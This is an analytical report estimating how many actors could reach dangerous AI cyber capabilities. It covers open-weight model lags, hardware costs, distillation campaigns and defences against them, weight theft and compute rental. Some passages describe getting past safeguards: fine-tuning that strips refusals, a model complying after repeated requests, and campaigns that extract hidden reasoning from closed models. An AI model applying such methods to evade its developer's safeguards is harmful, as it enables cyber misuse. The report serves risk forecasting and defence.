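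| 4o4-ai | Length of cyber tasks | GLM-5 | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | New cyber ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

Some of the disagreement comes from the date each estimate counts back from. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe GLM-5.3 as level with the best closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which suggests that Epoch AI counted back from October. Z.ai had announced the model in August, and counting from then, the lag would be four to five months, within AISI's range. Faisal puts Kimi K3.1 Pro about four and a half months behind Mythos 5, which fits Kimi's release as a hosted model in October, not the publication of its weights in November.

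How open models compare with closed ones also depends on the skill tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models lag by about seven months at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Mozilla found them ahead at building websites but behind at finding several facts in a very long text, where DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89%. On professional work graded by experts, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means winning about 63% of comparisons.

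Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, object to drawing one trend through all these results because each benchmark is useful only for a time. Researchers design a test to distinguish current models, developers work to raise their scores, and once most models do well, the test no longer separates them. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and models that act as agents. In each, a closed developer moved ahead with an advance, then others worked out what it had done and caught up. Cloutier and colleagues ran a different set of benchmarks for each era and found that the time open models took to match the era's first closed model halved from one era to the next.

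If they are right, a lag measured late in an era will underestimate the lag after the next advance. AISI gave a similar warning in July, when it declined to predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Four months later Moonshot published a model comparable to Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges, so this advance, at least, did not take long to reach operators.

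Comparing only publicly available models understates the gap between closed and open-weight models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and the comparison also omits models offered only to selected customers. If a closed developer holds a model back for three months and an open-weight model matches it four months after its release, operators of the open-weight model are seven months behind the closed developer. Longer delays before closed releases would shorten the measured lag even if open-weight developers worked no faster.

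### The hardware an operator needs

Downloading a large model is free, but running it at a useful speed requires enough fast memory to hold all its parameters. The memory needed in bytes is the number of parameters multiplied by the bits used to store each one, divided by 8. Developers usually train with 16 bits per parameter. Operators can round the parameters to 8 or 4 bits, which saves memory but lowers quality somewhat.

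Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as "3T-class", so it needs about as much memory as K3. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and a standard server holds eight H100s, for a total of 640 gigabytes. The table prices each chip at $36,000, Epoch AI's figure for an H100 with its share of servers and networking.

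| Model | Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | Servers | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo | 16 | 2,200 GB | 4 | $1.2 million |
| Ergo | 8 | 1,100 GB | 2 | $580,000 |
| Ergo | 4 | 550 GB | 1 | $290,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 | 5,600 GB | 9 | $2.6 million |
| Kimi K3 | 8 | 2,800 GB | 5 | $1.4 million |
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 1,400 GB | 3 | $860,000 |

These are minimum figures, because the system also needs memory for the text it is working on. Newer chips have more memory, so an operator needs fewer of them. An operator who can tolerate very slow output could keep the weights in ordinary computer memory, which costs much less.

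Both models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters are used to produce each token. Ergo uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion. At two operations per active parameter, a token takes about 1.1 × 10^11 FLOP, and a run of 100 million tokens takes about 10^19. Eight H100s working at 40% of their peak could do that much arithmetic in about an hour. A real attack run would take considerably longer, because generating text keeps chips waiting for data from memory. Still, an organisation that owns one server can run a trillion-parameter model as often as it likes, but it can't run thousands of copies at once.

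### The cost of each task

AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on a cyber range, at the developers' advertised prices in July, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. It also compared pairs of models on short tasks that both always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while in the other pair Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. These are prices for hosted access, so an operator's own costs may differ. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August.

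Hardware limits who can be an independent operator far more than the cost of each task does. A successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro on AISI's new ranges cost about $42. If failed attempts cost the same, each success costs $140 when three in ten attempts succeed, and $420 when one in ten does. In a separate test, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack. If costs keep falling 5- to 10-fold a year, as *The Price of Progress* found for benchmark tasks, each attack would cost $100 to $200 a year later.

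### When consumer hardware catches up

The price of hardware is much less of an obstacle once a small model can do the same work. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. A copy of the analysis on the Longterm Wiki puts the lag at 6 to 12 months for a single top-end gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. Such a card can hold a model of up to about 40 billion parameters, roughly a seventieth of the size of Kimi K3.

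If the same lags hold, a capability that first appears in a closed model reaches organisations with a few servers after four to seven months, and owners of gaming computers after about a year. Dangerous capabilities may take longer to reach gaming computers. Epoch AI warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer than the scores suggest. A long attack on a network also depends on planning over many steps, where even GLM-5.2 stalled, and none of the cyber tests covered a model that fits on one gaming card. In September 2026 Mozilla found that the best model for a single server scored 10 points below the leader on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best for a single graphics processor scored 23 points below.

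### Tiers of user

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* divides potential users into four tiers by skill and resources. Ordinary users run a model with ready-made software and never change its weights. Skilled developers can adapt it with public tools on a single server. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build larger systems around it. Well-resourced actors have the expertise, private data and computing power of a model developer.

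Zhang grades skill and money separately. The skill scale starts with people who can only write prompts. It rises through those who can run a model on their own equipment and those who can build automated systems around it, up to experts who can alter the weights and pioneers who extend what the field can do. Combining Zhang's budget ranges with the hardware prices above, and a rental price of $2.74 an hour for an H100, gives a rough idea of what each budget can achieve:

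| Budget | What it pays for | What the actor could run |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | Up to 45 hours on a rented server | Ergo at 4 bits, for about two days |
| $1,000 to $50,000 | A gaming computer, or up to three months on a rented server | A small model indefinitely, or Ergo for a limited time |
| $50,000 to $1 million | Up to three servers | Ergo, or Kimi K3 at 4 bits, indefinitely |
| $1 million to $10 million | 3 to 34 servers | Several copies, or further training |
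| Over $10 million | More than 34 servers | Many copies at once |

Many organisations that could afford the hardware would still need time or new staff before they became operators. When Mozilla surveyed 1,411 developers about the difficulties of using open models, 27% named the cost of computing, 24% maintenance and 23% the complexity of deployment. Only 17% said that the models weren't good enough. Companies put open models into production less often than closed ones. Large companies did no better with open models than small ones, so more money did not help much.

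A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered copy, which ordinary users can then download without knowing how the team did it. Because one skilled group is enough to supply everyone else, a forecaster should estimate the number of people able to run an unsafe copy, which is much larger than the number able to make one.

### How much safeguards reduce the number

Open-weight developers can't control who has access to their models, so they mostly have to rely on training to prevent misuse. AISI found that recent open-weight models barely resisted its cyber tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused but complied after a few repeated requests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing. Further training can remove a model's refusals, sometimes with a small number of examples. According to the framework, even training for a harmless purpose can accidentally weaken them.

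Removing dangerous material from the training data is more durable, because an operator cannot reactivate knowledge that the model never had. A user can still supply the missing information while the model is running. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before it published the weights. Maier explains that the company aimed to reduce the model's ability to write working exploits, code that takes advantage of software flaws. The new model still matched Mythos 5 at attacking networks, but AISI did not test exploit writing, so the removal may have reduced that skill. However, Moonshot had already published Kimi K3, and anyone who kept a copy still has whatever skill the company removed from its successor.

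Z.ai tried a staged release of GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai first gave the model only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. It then widened access and published the weights once it finished its safety evaluations. This gave the partners time to prepare, but publishing the weights still added operators whom Z.ai could not monitor.

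The cyber results are weak evidence about other dangers. In August 2025 OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b on practical biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. According to Zhang, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. The gap between open and closed models on that test had almost disappeared by then, while a clear gap remained in cyberattacks.

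### Observed misuse

Attackers have begun to use open models. Axios reports that in August 2026 researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The centre found that the attacks were faster, more persistent and less expensive to run, but used no new methods. It said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

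This is good evidence that operators misuse open models, but weak evidence of how many do. The centre's account groups open models with resold access, and some of the attackers would have used a hosted model if no open one had existed. The attacks the centre saw also required much less capability than AISI's hardest tests. Counting incidents is therefore a poor way to estimate how many operators are past a high capability threshold.

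### Benefits, and the number of defenders

Most operators have ordinary reasons for wanting control over a model. A hospital or law firm can keep its data on its own machines, and a company can build a product on a model that nobody will change or withdraw. Safety researchers can study a model's internals, which a hosted service doesn't normally allow. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose crop disease on phones with no signal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that benefits like these may outweigh the added risk of a release.

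Publishing weights also increases the number of defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replies that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Zhang adds that an attacker needs only one weakness while a defender has to guard against them all, and cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards thinking that attackers have the advantage, at least in the short term.

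Even some supporters of open models have become less confident. Lambert (2026) wrote *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, which some called "Black October". Lambert observed that more people and money were going into repairs, but emergency response teams were under strain and the number of known vulnerabilities was still rising.

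How much an open-weight release helps defenders depends on what they could already use. A large software company can already pay for a stronger closed model and has several months to find flaws in its own software before open models catch up. The release does more for defenders who cannot send confidential code to a provider, cannot afford its prices, or have legitimate security work refused. Attackers can start using the weights immediately, without a provider watching, while defenders still have to install each fix on every vulnerable machine.

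## Distillation and stolen models

A developer that keeps its weights private can still lose some of its advantage, because anyone who can query the model can train another model on its answers. Companies that reach a capability threshold this way add to the number of capable actors today. The number of such companies in future depends partly on how much they gain from copying and whether the leading developers can stop it.

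### How a student learns from a teacher

The simplest form of distillation is supervised fine-tuning. The developer takes a problem with a good solution and adjusts the student model's weights to make that solution more likely, one token at a time. Experts who can write good solutions to hard problems are expensive, but a strong teacher model can write millions. The teacher's working is usually more useful for training than its final answer. If the answer to a maths problem is 204, the answer alone gives the student one number to imitate, while the working may give it thousands of tokens.

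OpenAI and Anthropic therefore hide their models' full reasoning and show customers a summary. Anthropic found that a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8% (许, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*). OpenAI also found an advantage for full reasoning in coding and defensive security work (O’Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*).

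A teacher can also help less directly. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes developers using a stronger model to invent practice tasks, remove errors from training data and grade the student's work. Grading matters most in reinforcement learning, where the student attempts a problem many times and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Checking a sum is easy, but only a very capable grader can tell whether a student has converted a large program to another language without breaking it.

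Imitation doesn't replace reinforcement learning. On a long task, the student model makes mistakes the teacher would not have made, and the teacher's examples may not show how to recover from them. Epoch AI cites Nathan Lambert's view that a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task. So a follower still has to build practice environments and pay for the computing power to use them.

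Distillation makes reinforcement learning more productive, because a student model that never succeeds has no successes to reinforce. Suppose a student model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts. In a batch of 16 attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1.6%. If distillation raises its success rate to one in 20, that chance rises to 56%.

### Measured savings

The clearest public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which used its reasoning model R1 to teach several smaller Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba. Epoch AI compared their scores on AIME (a school mathematics competition), MATH (a larger set of competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions):

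| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of the teacher's score on MATH but little of its ability in science. It scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Without a teacher, a developer would need several times as much pre-training compute to match a distilled student's score on GPQA Diamond, and at least a hundred times as much to match its score on MATH.

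Epoch AI thinks distillation saves several-fold across a broad range of skills, though it considers the evidence patchy. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models are clearly worse at recalling facts. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than the one it was distilled from kept the same broad abilities.

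Followers also need fewer chips, because the leader's data centres generate the examples. CNAS argues that this leaves Chinese developers, who are short of computing power, with more of it for other uses.

How much distillation adds to a count of dangerous actors depends mainly on whether dangerous skills transfer along with useful ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that distillation can help a student model acquire dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning helps with almost everything. The teacher model's safeguards don't transfer. Kimi K3 is a partial counterexample to the transfer of dangerous skills, since its cyber skills lagged well behind its general ability.

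### The documented campaigns

Developers often distil their own models, and some sell tools that let customers do it. The dispute is about companies that copy a rival's model without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It based these attributions on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

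Anthropic's September report accused seven companies and gave totals for five of them:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
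| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The other two were MiniMax and SenseTime, which bought recorded conversations with Claude from data vendors. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* gives an earlier figure for Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. This figure overlaps with the September total, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

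The number of exchanges is only a rough measure of how much a follower learned. For example, Zhipu used most of its exchanges over ten days in June to clean up material it had already collected. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly using Claude to answer some of their own customers. If so, anyone testing those companies' hosted services might have been testing Claude, which is a good reason to test downloaded weights instead.

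In a joint advisory on distillation in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies say this has been happening since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". Together, Anthropic and the agencies have named eight companies.

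Parts of the advisory are careless. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out after that period and many months after R1. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions, but not for the original R1.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a smaller operation that began in early July 2026 and aimed to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign. OpenAI linked a core group to people working for Moonshot but published no evidence for this.

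China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American allegations on 9 September. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the ministry said the allegations lacked factual and legal grounds and called distillation a widely used, neutral technique. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but the article included no reply. SCSP reports that Alibaba denied a separate allegation about its supply of chips.

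Large-scale copying very probably took place, whether or not it was legal. Anthropic's allegations are detailed, and OpenAI and the US agencies accuse some of the same companies. However, the accusers compete with these companies or want to restrict them, and outsiders cannot check the account records.

### How much followers depend on copying

It is much less clear how far the followers would have got alone. In Senate testimony in April 2026, Toner (2026) said there was strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but called distillation "far from the only factor" in their progress. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges policymakers to establish how much distillation contributes before restricting AI models further. SCSP acknowledges that Chinese engineers have made real advances, and that benchmark scores cannot separate these from the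 effects of copying.

According to CNAS, a proper test of how much distillation helps would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. This would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that no outsider has. Comparing the models' strengths and weaknesses doesn't answer the question either. Chinese models do relatively well at programming and worse on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI, but this could be because programming is easier to distil, or because Chinese developers put their limited resources into skills that customers pay for.

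CNAS also argues that companies in such a competitive market would not copy on this scale unless they benefited from it. This is a good reason to think that copying helps, but a weak reason to think it is essential, since cheap copying can be worthwhile even if it improves the product only a little.

The amount of data in Anthropic's February account supports a large effect on MiniMax much better than on DeepSeek. Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges in that account contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS says that each company's portion would be orders of magnitude larger than the 6.4 billion tokens DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. An even split would give each company only 8 to 21 times as much, and the real split was very uneven. At Lambert's rate of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning set. But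 DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in July would contain over 100 billion tokens at the same rate.

### If the new defences hold

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the figure refers to reasoning tokens. Anthropic restricted access to Claude's reasoning, trained classifiers to block attempts to extract it, and made repeated attempts more expensive.

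OpenAI followed in November with *Combatting adversarial distillation*. O’Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, 54.0% of attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that OpenAI has banned thousands of linked accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others.

Cutting the data that distillers collect by 99% would hinder them far more than cutting it by 90%. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. If the companies in the February account had collected 90% less, they would still have had 15 to 40 billion tokens between them. With 99% less, they would have had 1.5 to 4 billion. Collecting as much as DeepSeek did in 14 days would take about 140 days after a 90% cut and nearly four years after a 99% cut. A 140-day delay is about as long as the lag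 between open and closed models, but over nearly four years the data would become obsolete before the follower had enough.

Followers may also need more data as tasks get longer. Four billion tokens could hold 400,000 worked examples of 10,000 tokens each, but only 400 examples of 10 million tokens. A cut in followers' data that barely affects how well they copy mathematical reasoning could therefore greatly affect how well they copy skills such as planning a long cyberattack.

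Even if followers had no access to a model's hidden reasoning, they could still train on its summaries and final answers. In Anthropic's own experiment, the student model trained on summaries still solved 71.8% of the software problems. To judge how much of the teacher's help remained, we would also need the same student's score without a teacher.

Followers blocked from copying one model can also switch to another. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy the cyber skills of Claude Fable, gave up because of Fable's safeguards, and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. If each of five leaders had an independent 80% chance of blocking copying, the chance that all five succeeded would be only 33%. CNAS says that once one Chinese developer has acquired a capability, others can distil from that developer's model. If that model's weights are public, no company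 can block access to it.

Blocking copying has drawbacks that may make the leading developers less willing to do it. According to 许, Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. O’Shei objects to hiding a model's reasoning because customers need to see it to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

A leader can better protect its best model by not selling it to the public. As of September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which it offers only to selected customers. But Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new cyber ranges, apparently without Moonshot needing access to that model. Moonshot may have learned from other strong models, and the US agencies say it used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

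The defences are too new to have affected followers' results. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro the same month Anthropic announced its figures, so it had probably collected most of its training data earlier. A widening gap between leaders and followers in 2027, especially on long tasks, would be better evidence that the defences work.

### Counting followers with and without a teacher

A follower company that loses access to its teacher model keeps the model it already has, but the loss affects whether and when it can reach the next threshold.

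The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that a student's ability depends partly on how many of the teacher's outputs its developer can obtain and how much computing power is available to train it. If distillation cuts the cost of reaching a threshold by a factor d, and that cost falls by a factor g each year for everyone, then a follower with a constant budget that loses its teacher is delayed by

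ln d ÷ ln g years

If g is 4.5, losing access to distillation delays a follower by about 9 months if distillation saves threefold and 13 months if it saves fivefold. For a narrow skill where it saves a hundredfold, as it may on MATH, the delay is about three years. A larger budget would shorten all three delays. Leaders who stop followers from distilling their models would therefore gain about a year on broad abilities, and perhaps much longer on a dangerous skill that is narrow and easy to copy.

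A rough count of thirteen includes the five American developers that were within a factor of ten of the largest known training run in June 2025 and the eight Chinese companies that Anthropic and the US agencies have named. Suppose all thirteen could reach some new threshold if the eight still had access to the models they distill from. Without that access, the count would be between 5 and 13, depending on how many of the eight could reach the threshold on their own.

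The answer depends on how far the threshold is behind the frontier. If the leaders passed it more than a year ago, 5 is probably too low, because several of the eight companies train their own models from scratch and spend heavily on experiments. If only the newest American models have passed it, a number close to 5 is plausible for the first year. Thirteen may be too high even with teachers, since the accusations show that these companies copied, but not that each built a model good enough to pass the threshold.

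### Theft of weights

A group that steals a model's weights becomes an operator once it has the chips to run them. It needs no training run, and it gets skills that the developer's filters normally block. The theft does not make it a builder, but it can train other models on the stolen model's outputs, and no provider can hide the reasoning or close its account. One theft could therefore undo the defences against distillation.

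The files are not large. At 4 bits per parameter, a model the size of Amazon's Ergo would fit on a portable drive.

There is little public evidence of how well laboratories protect their weights. CNAS says that American developers have invested heavily in cybersecurity and in programmes to catch disloyal staff, but spending doesn't show whether they could stop a determined intelligence service. The distillation campaigns weakly suggest that the companies involved had not stolen the models they were copying, since a company with Claude's weights could have generated its own examples. It might still have preferred to use Anthropic's computing power. The campaigns provide no evidence about whether governments have stolen models, which they would have good reason to keep secret.

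A thief who keeps stolen weights secret adds one operator. If the thief or a later leaker published them, thousands more could run the model, as with an open-weight release, but the developer would have had no chance to remove dangerous knowledge first.

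## Rented computing power and hosted models

Running stolen weights takes chips, and training a model takes thousands of them, but the chips can be rented. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A list of the world's largest chip owners would therefore include Oracle but omit OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers.

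### Who uses the world's chips

Epoch AI estimated how much computing power five American developers had for research, training and serving customers in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent, Google |
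| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly its parent, Meta |
| xAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own data centres |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip companies had sold about 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's working capacity was about 16 million if installation takes three months and 12 million if it takes six. It concludes that these five developers, probably the best supplied in the world, used less than half. The medians add up to 38% of 16 million and 51% of 12 million, so the conclusion holds unless installation takes six months or more.

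Ownership figures are also a poor guide to how much computing power Google and Meta devote to frontier AI. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, but around half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business. Meta owned more than OpenAI rented, but in mid-2025 about half of Meta's capacity went to the systems that choose posts and advertisements for its users. Much of the world's remaining capacity probably goes to smaller language-model developers, companies that run open-weight models, and developers of image, biology and robotics models.

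These shares will soon be out of date, because Epoch AI finds that the amount of new capacity doubles every nine months. In one illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Within five years they have over 80%. But the total has grown 243-fold, so everyone else together has about 48 times as much computing power as at the start. Epoch AI doubts that growth can continue at this pace without a dramatic change in the economy. If it did, the leaders' share would be a poor guide to how many other developers could afford to reach a fixed threshold.

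### Renting from a rival

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the data centre where xAI trained Grok-3. It has over 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). xAI still uses the larger Colossus 2, but Anthropic is renting part of that too. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, disclosed in its prospectus that Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to CIO&Leader's *Anthropic leases Musk's Colossus Data Center for over US $40 Billion*.

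Elon Musk said SpaceX reserved the right to take the computing power back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm, and called this a new form of supply chain risk for Anthropic.

The deal doesn't make the two companies one actor. Anthropic also rents from Amazon and Google, and if it lost Colossus 1 it would still have its weights, its staff and most of its chips. A small laboratory that rents everything from one company is much less independent, because that company could end a training run halfway through. The laboratory is still a builder as defined here, since it doesn't rely on a rival's model, but a forecaster should record which company it rents from.

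### What a rented training run costs

An H100 working at 40% of its peak performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A training run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

or about 69 million chip-hours. That is about 29,000 chips for 100 days. Rental prices depend on the length of the contract and on who collects the data. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracks advertised prices from 75 providers, while SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an index that combines market prices with surveys of contracts.

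| Price per H100-hour | Source | Cost of 69 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| $2.10–2.70 | One-year contracts, April 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | $146–188 million |
| $2.74 | Actual transactions, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $190 million |
| $2.82 | Combined index (SemiAnalysis) | $196 million |
| $3.26 | Median reserved price, November 2026 (Sarı) | $226 million |
| $3.92 | Median price without a commitment, November 2026 (Sarı) | $272 million |

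At the one-year price, a developer pays for the whole year even if its training run ends after 100 days. Renting 29,000 chips for a year means paying $530 million to $680 million for 253 million hours. Developers that run many experiments could use the hours left after training. A developer could instead rent 7,900 chips and train for the whole year, but the frontier would have advanced by then.

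Buying 29,000 chips at $36,000 each would cost just over $1 billion. Renting them at $2.74 an hour cuts the money needed for a single run by a factor of about 5.5. In the entry model N(B) = cB^(−a), with a between 0.4 and 0.8, two to four times as many organisations can afford the lower price. However, an organisation that buys the chips can use them again for years.

A run of 10^25 FLOP needs 2,900 chips for 100 days, which costs about $19 million at the same price of $2.74 per chip-hour. Many universities, companies and government agencies have budgets of that size. Experiments, staff and data would add to the cost of this final run.

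### Why spare capacity gives only an upper bound

If the world had 16 million working H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and the five developers used 6.1 million, about 9.9 million remained, enough for 340 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP. The number of organisations that could have rented enough chips for one such run was certainly far lower.

Most of the 9.9 million were already busy, and many were under long contracts. A company that wants to start a large run has to find unreserved chips or outbid whoever is using them. This was very difficult in early 2026. SemiAnalysis lists H100s without a commitment as sold out from February to April, and attributes this to rising demand for Claude, the popularity of open models, and new laboratories that had just raised money. In November Sarı could confirm that chips were available for only 30% of H100 listings and 15% of those for the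 newer B200. Many providers don't publish their stock, and a listing can represent any number of chips, so these percentages show only that a customer can't count on finding chips.

The chips also have to work together. During training they constantly exchange results over very fast connections, so 29,000 chips spread across dozens of providers cannot replace one cluster. Amazon offers H100 and H200 clusters of up to 20,000 chips, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026). A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 145 days on a cluster that size. Even a very large data centre may be unsuitable for training if it mixes chip types. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that xAI could no longer train Grok on Colossus 1 for this reason, and that Anthropic runs existing models there instead.

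Large blocks of chips may cost more per hour than the index prices. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Dividing this by the capacity of Colossus 1 alone gives at most $5.70 per H100-equivalent-hour. The real rate must be lower because the payment also covers part of Colossus 2. At $5.70, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $400 million.

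Few companies can supply 29,000 connected chips. They would want to know who the customer was and whether it could pay for the full term, and they could refuse. The world has more than enough chips for many runs of 10^26 FLOP, but the number of renters depends on money, contracts and permission.

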